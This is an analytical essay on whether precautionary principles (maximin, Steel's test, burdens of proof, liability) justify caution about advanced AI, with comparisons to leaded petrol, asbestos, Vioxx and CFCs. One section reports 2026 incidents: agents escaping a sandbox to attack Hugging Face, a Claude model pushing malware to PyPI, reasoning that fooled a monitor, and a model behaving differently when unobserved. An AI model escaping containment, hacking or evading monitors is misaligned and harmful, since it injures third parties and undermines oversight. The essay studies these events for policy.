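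Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) bases it on three claims: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss; politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later; and risk, where people can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein traces this last distinction to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both insisted on it in 1921.

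Two of these claims concern mistakes that a careful user of expected value would avoid anyway. A planner who multiplies the loss by its probability accounts for its size without a special principle. Only the point about uncertainty is a reason to go beyond expected value.

Sunstein also accepts that removing the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. A ban on AI that only a worldwide police state could enforce might be an example. He has stayed wary of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under certain conditions. In his book *Averting Catastrophe*, he argues that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

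### When should people plan for the worst?

An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why maximin needs conditions. Option A is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly. Option B is worth 15 if things go well and 5 if they go badly. Under maximin, people should choose A because its worst outcome is better. This holds even if there is only a 1% chance of things going badly, when the expected value of B is 14.9 and that of A is 6.99.

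In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could sensibly live by the maximin rule. Suppose someone in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, they must take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where it gives better advice. He draws on John Rawls, who used the rule to ask what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. People should follow maximin, on Gardiner's account, when:

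- they can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that caution secures
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count

Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet these conditions, because there are good statistics on plane crashes and the better job matters a great deal. Gardiner thinks the principle fits familiar cases of precaution, such as buying insurance and limiting climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that precaution is a collection of different practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. If so, a principle that suits climate change might still be wrong for AI.

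### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Estimates of the risk from AI are insecure. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates too unreliable to guide policy, but their view removes one obstacle to applying maximin, which they may not have intended.

Extinction is also unacceptable to nearly everyone. Permanent disempowerment is a less clear case, because some people might accept a comfortable life in which humans no longer had control.

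Whether the threat is realistic depends on the standard. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence, and has precedents or close analogies. AI systems sometimes learn goals that their developers didn't intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. These are precedents for losing control of an AI system, though not for extinction. They seem enough to make the threat credible in Resnik's sense, which doesn't require it to be likely.

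The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy and prosperous person might nearly meet it if the only gain were money, because under bounded utility even infinite wealth adds little. But someone who expects to die within a year without new medicine has an enormous amount to gain, and caution guarantees them only that year. Gardiner's principle also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable, and a dying patient can reasonably deny that it is.

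One way to defend the condition is to adopt the economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of it, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A dying patient with grandchildren might badly want the medicine and still see human extinction this way, but other patients could disagree without making a logical error. Aldred's reading also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether any gain could justify a risk of extinction.

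The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends precaution on climate change by comparing two mistakes. Society might waste money on an unnecessary precaution, or it might leave later generations in conditions so harsh that justice becomes impossible. She thinks justice requires people to risk wasting the money. This argument is less decisive for AI, because unnecessary caution could lead to many deaths as well as wasted money.

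Whether maximin favours caution also depends on whose worst outcome counts. For humanity as a whole, the worst outcome is extinction, so maximin favours caution. But Rawls was concerned with the people who are worst off. If an AI launch fails, they die soon along with everyone else, and if there is no launch, many of them die soon anyway. A planner who considers only the worst-off people now alive therefore has little reason to wait. The maximin case for caution depends on valuing humanity's survival for reasons beyond the interests of the individuals who would die.

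### Regret and equal chances

Other rules for deciding without probabilities can give the opposite advice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. For each possible situation, a planner works out how much worse each option is than the best one available. The planner then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With Bostrom's figures for average years of life remaining, the two rules disagree:

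| | If AI is safe | If AI is fatal | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Under maximin, the planner should never launch, because 40 years is better than none. Under minimax regret, the planner should launch, because losing 40 years is a smaller regret than missing 1,360. Hansson defends maximin by arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case. That may be what the word means, but a word's meaning doesn't determine which rule people should follow.

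Concern for later generations can reverse the recommendation of minimax regret. The rule favors refusing to launch if people value the future that extinction would cut off at more than 1,320 years of life for each person alive today. In a world of 8 billion, that equals about 130 billion future lives of 80 years, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's principle is redundant. He argues that people who can't estimate probabilities should treat the possible outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected value, which he says gives the same advice in the cases Gardiner's principle covers. But the advice from this method can depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the possibilities are "AI kills everyone" and "AI is safe", each gets a probability of 50%, which is above Bostrom's cut-off of 44% with discounting,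 so people should not launch. If someone divides "AI is safe" into fast growth and slow growth, the probability of extinction falls to a third and people should launch, even though the danger hasn't changed.

Lara Buchak, whose rule for cautious choice gives worse outcomes extra weight, argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. On this view, the reason for caution would remain even with better estimates of the probabilities, and people could give the worst case extra weight while still considering other outcomes.

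### Rival catastrophes

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson objected that precaution against mere possibilities undermines itself. Pascal's case for believing in God fails if, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the precaution, since that might end in catastrophe too, and the two possibilities cancel out.

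The objection succeeds against rules that a bare possibility can trigger. Gardiner's principle excludes far-fetched catastrophes, but some dangers of going without advanced AI are also credible. The background risk of 0.1% a year from the discussion of Binder's model adds up to a 4.9% chance of extinction over 50 years, about the same as the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers. If superintelligence could remove that background risk, extinction would be a credible worst case whether or not people built it, and maximin couldn't choose between the two options. A planner would have to compare how likely extinction was under each, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

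The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. The conflict is easiest to see with a rule that always favours the option less likely to be fatal. This rule is inconsistent with most people's belief that a large enough benefit can justify a small enough extra risk of death, as when they drive to see a friend.

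The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that Peterson's argument assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and judge which are more likely, while precautionary principles are meant for situations where they can't. This is a fair reply, but it helps less when either choice could credibly lead to catastrophe, because people then need some idea of which catastrophe is more likely. A defender of precaution could also say that a risk people accept for themselves may be wrong to impose on all of humanity. That is reasonable for a 5% risk, but if it held for every risk, however small, people could do nothing at all.

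### Steel's consistency test

Steel's version of the principle answers these objections more directly. It has the form "if a threat of this kind is supported by evidence of this kind, take this precaution", and it requires these parts to be in proportion. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it (consistency), and people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test (efficiency). To apply the principle, people pick a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence under which its recommendations are still consistent.

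Suppose a precautionary principle aims to avoid existential catastrophe. If any conceivable danger counts, the principle implies that we should both ban advanced AI and not ban it, so the standard of evidence is too low. If only dangers with a scientifically credible mechanism count, AI may still qualify. The same standard could rule out a permanent worldwide ban, because enforcing it might create a lasting tyranny. A temporary halt to training the most capable systems might be acceptable, as might compulsory outside testing. People should then choose the less burdensome option that meets the target.

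This is a good answer to the claim that precaution must forbid everything, and it favours narrow measures over sweeping ones. But people can disagree about whether a measure is consistent. Someone who thinks a halt would leave humanity exposed to engineered diseases will say the halt is inconsistent too. Steel's method then requires a stricter standard of evidence, and the two sides return to arguing about which danger has better evidence behind it.

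### A burden of proof for superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The burden of proof would fall on developers of the most capable AI, who would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each agreed limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow.

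The Rio and Wingspread versions require somebody to identify a threat first, whereas Altman and Brockman's proposal requires a developer to make its case once it reaches a certain level of capability, even if nobody has found anything wrong. That requirement suits a danger that might appear without warning.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient, but a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily more dangerous. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual concern.

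The proposal also needs a standard of proof. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any training run that uses rewards to improve a leading model. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it is hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. Requiring the standard used for nuclear plants may amount to a ban for now, but a standard low enough for developers to meet today may offer little protection.

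Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) concludes that their proposal amounts to no limits at all. This goes too far, since any burden of proof allows people to proceed once they meet it. But the lack of an independent judge is a serious gap, because if OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, it doesn't have to prove that to anyone else.

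Altman and Brockman also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This preference does not imply maximin, because it compares two certain outcomes. A patient who would rather skip an operation than die from it might still accept a 2% risk of death. The statement leaves open what chance of losing control OpenAI would accept, and in the same post they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

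They want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is a good reason for a common standard, and also a reason to doubt that any company would hold itself to a strict one for long if its rivals didn't.

### The case for open innovation

Defenders of open innovation would leave the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Sunstein quotes John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House in the early 2000s, as saying that the American government regarded a universal precautionary principle as mythical, "like a unicorn". Graham argued in 2004 that technology improves through trial and error, and that precaution disrupts this process. Others add that many inventions that have made life safer exist only because people took risks. If so, a society that tries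 to avoid every danger may end up less safe.

Businesses can also use precaution to keep out competitors. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who appealed to it against American rivals, who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops. With AI, a large company can afford to write a long safety case, but a small company or a group of volunteers may not. Strict rules could therefore leave control of the technology with a few firms. OpenAI itself says in its post that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

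These are strong reasons not to apply the Wingspread version to every AI product, since developers can correct most faults after release. But nobody can correct an extinction, so the value of learning by trial and error is a poor argument against a rule that covers only systems capable of causing one. The remaining objection is that such a rule might also hold back defences against diseases or cyberattacks, though a carefully written rule could partly exempt them.

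Steel reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. He found that often nothing had been regulated, and that the regulations that did exist were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This suggests that critics have exaggerated how much precaution has harmed innovation. But a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI would be a far larger intervention than a warning label, so it could do far more harm.

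## How far past hazardous products are a guide to AI

People who prefer trial and error to precaution can point to many dangerous products that societies eventually restricted. Leaded petrol, asbestos and the painkiller Vioxx all did great harm, but in each case people discovered the harm, limited or stopped sales, and sometimes compensated the victims. How much these cases should reassure us about AI depends on what made those corrections possible.

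### Leaded petrol, asbestos and Vioxx

American garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For about 40 years, the industry paid for most of the research on the additive's safety. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, and the UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. James Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that average blood lead in the United States had fallen by 78% since the late 1970s, but the fall came too late for people who had already grown up. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million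 points.

A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so people still die of them in countries that banned asbestos long ago. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. By 2002, according to the research institute RAND, about 730,000 Americans had claimed compensation, and companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on the cases. Dozens of the companies went bankrupt.

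Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. In a trial published the following year, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial used a placebo instead, and 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

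### What the corrections depended on

The harm done by past hazardous products could be measured because people survived to count the victims. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied men who had worked for at least 20 years at an asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted fewer than one. Nobody could do such a study if AI caused human extinction. If AI permanently disempowered people, they could still study what had happened to them, but they couldn't use the results to change it.

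Doll also needed people who hadn't worked with asbestos, and the Vioxx researchers needed patients on a placebo. Without the placebo group, 46 heart attacks and strokes among nearly 1,300 middle-aged and older patients might have looked like bad luck. An AI that killed everyone would leave no unexposed group, but a gradual loss of human control might leave one for a while, if some countries kept people in charge of their firms and ministries and others didn't. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would then push the cautious countries to follow the rest, removing the comparison when it was becoming most useful.

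People must also be able to withdraw a product once they discover that it is dangerous. Merck could recall Vioxx, and patients could switch to other painkillers. Asbestos was harder to withdraw because builders had already put it into millions of walls and roofs, where much of it remains. AI could resemble either. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A very capable system with the wrong goals might also copy itself or resist being switched off, a problem that neither Vioxx nor asbestos posed.

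Most importantly, these societies had time to respond. Leaded petrol was on sale for nearly a century, and the delay in banning it killed a great many people, but it never threatened the survival of any country. The harm was bounded, which is one of the five assumptions behind an ordinary net-benefit argument. A sudden AI catastrophe might be over before anyone had identified the cause. A gradual one would leave more time, but time helps only while people keep the power to act. Asbestos victims had as much right to sue in 1990 as in 1960, whereas people slowly losing control of their institutions can do less each year.

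### Why liability cannot deter extinction

Courts and insurers helped with this by making harm expensive. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator is watching. This incentive weakens once the damage is more than the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when people or firms are "judgment-proof", meaning they can't pay in full what they legally owe.

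Suppose a firm could spend $3 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Society should want the precaution, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But if the firm has only $200 billion, it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the precaution reduces the firm's expected loss by only 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so the firm skips it.

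A negligence rule works better here, because the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Without the precaution it expects to lose $4 billion (2% of $200 billion), and with the precaution it spends $3 billion and owes nothing. It therefore takes the precaution, and would do so as long as it had more than $150 billion. Shavell showed that, beyond this example, negligence is the better rule whenever firms can't pay for all the harm they might do. But it requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been, and even the developers of the most advanced AI disagree about that.

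Judgment-proof firms also take up dangerous activities too often, as Shavell (2005) explains, because they don't face the full expected harm. A government can require a minimum level of assets or insurance, which may work for a haulage company, but no firm could hold enough to cover extinction. A company worth $1 trillion could expect to lose at most $10 billion from a 1% risk of ruin, less than a four-thousandth of the $47 trillion it would take to compensate Americans for a 1% risk of death. After an extinction no court would exist to collect damages, and after a takeover no court could enforce a judgment against whoever was in control.

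The company's managers would die in an extinction too, so they have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on any court. But each of them may collect a large share of the profits, and as Binder found, selfish people who want to survive can still accept more risk than is good for humanity.

Insurance can't fill the gap either. Insurers can cover car accidents because they see many similar claims and only a few drivers crash at once, but extinction would bring every claim at the same time. Insurers are wary even of much smaller AI disasters. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that they appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could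 exceed what insurers can cover. The company had also promised some parties unlimited cover for certain losses, and its insurance hadn't fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is a useful warning, though it may mean only that the risk is hard to estimate. A refusal also doesn't stop an industry that the government wants. When private insurers wouldn't fully cover America's first nuclear power plants, Congress limited the owners' liability in 1957 and promised public money beyond what the insurers would pay. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, likewise wants the government to help build an insurance market for AI so that more businesses adopt it. That could be sensible for ordinary business losses, but for the largest risks, public support could remove one of the few signs that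 a developer is taking on more danger than it can pay for.

### Charging firms for near misses

A court might award damages before a catastrophe if no one could collect them afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such an accident, in which an AI system used by a drug company shows that it has the wrong goals while it can still do only limited damage. Ordinary damages would compensate the people it hurt but would not account for the much worse outcome the company had risked.

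In a simple version of the idea, a court charges the firm

D = pL/q

where p is the chance of the uninsurable disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the risk. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident is 10%, the court should charge $100 billion when one occurs. The firm then expects to pay $10 billion, as much as the risk it imposes on others.

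If the chance of a revealing accident is only 1%, the charge rises to $1 trillion and the firm is probably judgment-proof again. For extinction, the firm becomes judgment-proof at very low levels of risk. If a firm and its insurers can pay $100 billion and the chance of a revealing accident is 10%, the scheme can charge in full only for a risk to American lives of up to about 2 in a million. At higher risks it still makes the firm more careful, but not as careful as it should be. Courts would also need a usable value for p, which researchers can't agree on. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, but this scheme could call for awards thousands of times the ordinary damages.

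Weil's broader plan deals with part of this. According to Harvard College's announcement of a talk by him (2026), it combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that the plan does not work if a danger gives no warning through smaller accidents, because there is then no earlier harm to charge developers for. He adds that developers might move to countries with weaker rules and that governments can often exempt themselves from liability.

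The charge could even be counterproductive, because a firm might train its systems not to cause embarrassing small accidents while leaving the larger danger unchanged. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says that damages should depend heavily on how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophic risk. The principle is right, but a court would find the link hard to judge because the catastrophe has never happened.

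### A record that only survivors can read

The fact that no technology has yet wiped out humanity is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any society that can look back on its history will find that it survived.

If 100 societies each build a technology with a 50% risk of extinction, and another 100 each build one with a 1% risk, about 50 of the first group and 99 of the second will survive. Historians in all of the surviving societies can truthfully write that those who predicted extinction were wrong. A historian who doesn't know which group their society was in should think the safer group more likely, but only by about two to one (99 to 50), even though the other group's technology was 50 times as dangerous.

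People survive to count the victims of a hazardous product, but no one could record a catastrophe that had prevented people from existing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" and argued that anyone who estimates the frequency of disasters directly from the historical record will underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. The record of smaller disasters is less distorted, so it is better evidence.

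Disempowerment is different, since its victims may survive to describe it. Many peoples have lost control of their land and government to a stronger power, and some got it back after a century or more. Their history is a reason to doubt that such a loss must be permanent. But the powers that ruled them depended on human soldiers and workers, and a power with advanced AI might not.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

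Consumer products have already come close to doing planetary harm through chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made refrigerators and spray cans work without poisoning anybody. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, points out that Thomas Midgley invented both CFCs for refrigeration and the lead additive for petrol.

In 1974, more than 40 years after Midgley's invention, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production.

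Many of the things that usually help people correct a mistake were missing. The whole planet was exposed, so the British team had no unexposed place to compare with and had to rely on their own measurements at the same station since the 1950s. Courts also played little part. But only a few companies made CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and ozone slowly forms again once the chlorine has gone. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

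This is the most encouraging of the product cases, because governments acted on a theory and stopped a global harm before it became a catastrophe. But Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, thought that humanity had also been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 to 100 times as much ozone as chlorine. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. Chemists probably would not yet have had the knowledge or instruments to find the cause.

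Even that disaster might not have been existential. People would have noticed the burns and failing crops, and some would probably have survived to investigate. Crutzen's example still matters because nobody in the industry chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. The same companies, with the same regulators and the same good intentions, could have done far greater damage with a slightly different product. So the Montreal agreement's success is good evidence that governments can cooperate when they have time, but it doesn't show that they will have that time with a new technology.

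### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", the demand that people prove a thing safe before they try it. He argued that nobody can predict most dangers, and that the same things often bring both safety and harm, as a vaccine does. A society that blocks risky trials therefore loses protections it doesn't know it needs. He thought it does better to make many small trials and build up the wealth, knowledge and skill to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. Wildavsky accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger and know how to stop it.

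The philosopher Robert Goodin objected that trial and error works only if the errors are small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. Wildavsky answered that this is why the trials should be small and numerous. His answer is a good one whenever a small trial can cause only a small error.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar view to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't think anyone will give an untested system the power to destroy humanity. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. Organisations give a new technology more responsibility only as it proves reliable, so a system with bad judgment should fail while the stakes are low.

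They also answer the worry that an AI might behave well until it has enough power. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect their own systems and use other AI to detect it. If a bad system gets through, cybersecurity and controls on dangerous materials provide further protection. On this view, the government's main task is to improve resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies could make things worse by creating a single point of failure and leaving defenders without good tools.

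Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out the impact. The comparison is helpful but limited, because observing an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth. Some AI research is equally harmless, but other questions may be answerable only by building the more capable system that people are worried about.

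The AI Futures Project, which modelled Amodei's waiting period, rejects much of this picture. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough without giving them the right goals. The gradual view could also miss a danger even if it is right about each harm separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, concentrated wealth and other lesser harms might worsen one another and add up to a catastrophe. A society could then fail to correct the last of these harms because the earlier ones had already weakened its courts, press and elections.

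### The break-ins of 2026

An incident in 2026 came close to testing both sides' predictions. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information about how their test was graded. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent groups published in August. One of those groups, the research organisation METR, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged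 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, its Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used a password or key stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

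In many ways the incidents support the gradual view. The harm was small, and in the cases Anthropic studied, the models left a full record of their actions. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It could also rerun a model from any point with altered evidence, which gave it a better comparison group than Doll had. Discovery took months, compared with five years for Vioxx and decades for asbestos. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stress in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done. They add that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

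The way people found out is less reassuring. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic searched only because a rival had made a disclosure, and its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August. By then the company had trained several newer models. The public learned as much as it did partly because the companies chose to speak. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's new law on advanced AI didn't even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

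Like Merck's theory about naproxen, Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its product. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the targets were real. Its pre-release audits hadn't found misalignment this severe. In a trial, a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

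The incidents count most heavily against the idea that a bad system will fail an early, harmless test, because here the test itself caused the damage. Slow adoption by businesses was no protection either, because developers were still evaluating the models. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They keep their overall view but want developers to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling them. These revisions are fair, but they make the gradual view depend more on how companies behave and less on how technology normally spreads.

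### What small failures can teach

A small failure can reveal a cause that would also matter in a large one. The 2026 incidents exposed weak barriers around tests and a tendency in some models to explain away evidence that they should stop. Developers can work on both problems. In a later simulation of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. That is progress, but the newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

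Developers can learn much less from small failures about dangers that don't appear on a small scale. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, with four percentage points coming from faults that cause visible accidents first and one from faults that don't. If developers learned perfectly from every accident, they would reduce the risk only to 1%. They would also stop seeing accidents, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the risk was gone.

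An AI that conceals its goals would have a fault of the second kind. Häggström argues that testing such a system is circular, because developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. He thinks released models have a good record mostly because their abilities are limited and haven't yet seriously challenged the tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But when its researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

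Defenders of the gradual view can reply that concealment is a skill, so weaker systems should try it and get caught before any AI can deceive everyone. Researchers have already caught some. This is the best reason to expect a warning even of hidden dangers, but it assumes that ability grows in small enough steps for somebody to catch the clumsy deceivers before the skilled ones arrive. It also assumes that developers respond by removing the cause of the deception. If they only retrain a model until they no longer catch it deceiving them, they may be left with one that deceives them better.

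### What does carry over

The product cases are still useful for the long period in which AI failures remain small enough to survive. One of their clearest lessons is that outsiders should investigate failures. The lead industry paid for reassurances about its own product for decades, Merck had an innocent explanation for its first bad trial, and Anthropic had to correct its own account within two months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly goes against its developers' intentions and to let independent investigators look for the causes of the worst ones. A legal duty to report would make this less dependent on companies' goodwill.

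CFCs are the best precedent for acting before the damage is visible. When American officials restricted them in 1978, they had a credible mechanism for ozone loss and some laboratory chemistry. They began with spray cans, the use people could most easily do without. A government could likewise restrict AI before a disaster confirms the theory, starting with the most dangerous uses.

Asbestos was expensive to remove once it had been built into many buildings. Gans recommends small experiments with AI and changes to institutions that would make its adoption easier to reverse. For example, a hospital or ministry might keep staff who can do the work without AI, and a developer might first release a model through servers it can shut down. If some regions or industries adopted AI later than others, researchers would also have a comparison group, as the Vioxx trials did.

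Liability also works for AI when the harm is one that firms can pay for. A company that has to compensate the victims of every break-in has a good reason to secure its tests, and that security may also help contain a more dangerous system. But courts, insurers and recalls would come too late for a harm that nobody could survive or reverse, so people have to do that work beforehand.

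## How small a risk of global catastrophe has been judged small enough

A few times, people have had to judge in advance whether an experiment might destroy the world. Physicists considered the danger before they tested the first atomic bomb and before they started new particle colliders, and each time they went ahead. Biologists who looked at building a new kind of bacterium have so far advised against it. In all these cases, as with advanced AI, nobody could count on learning from an accident.

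### The first atomic bomb

In July 1945 the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, under the code name Trinity. Physicists on the project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too. The reaction could then have spread around the planet.

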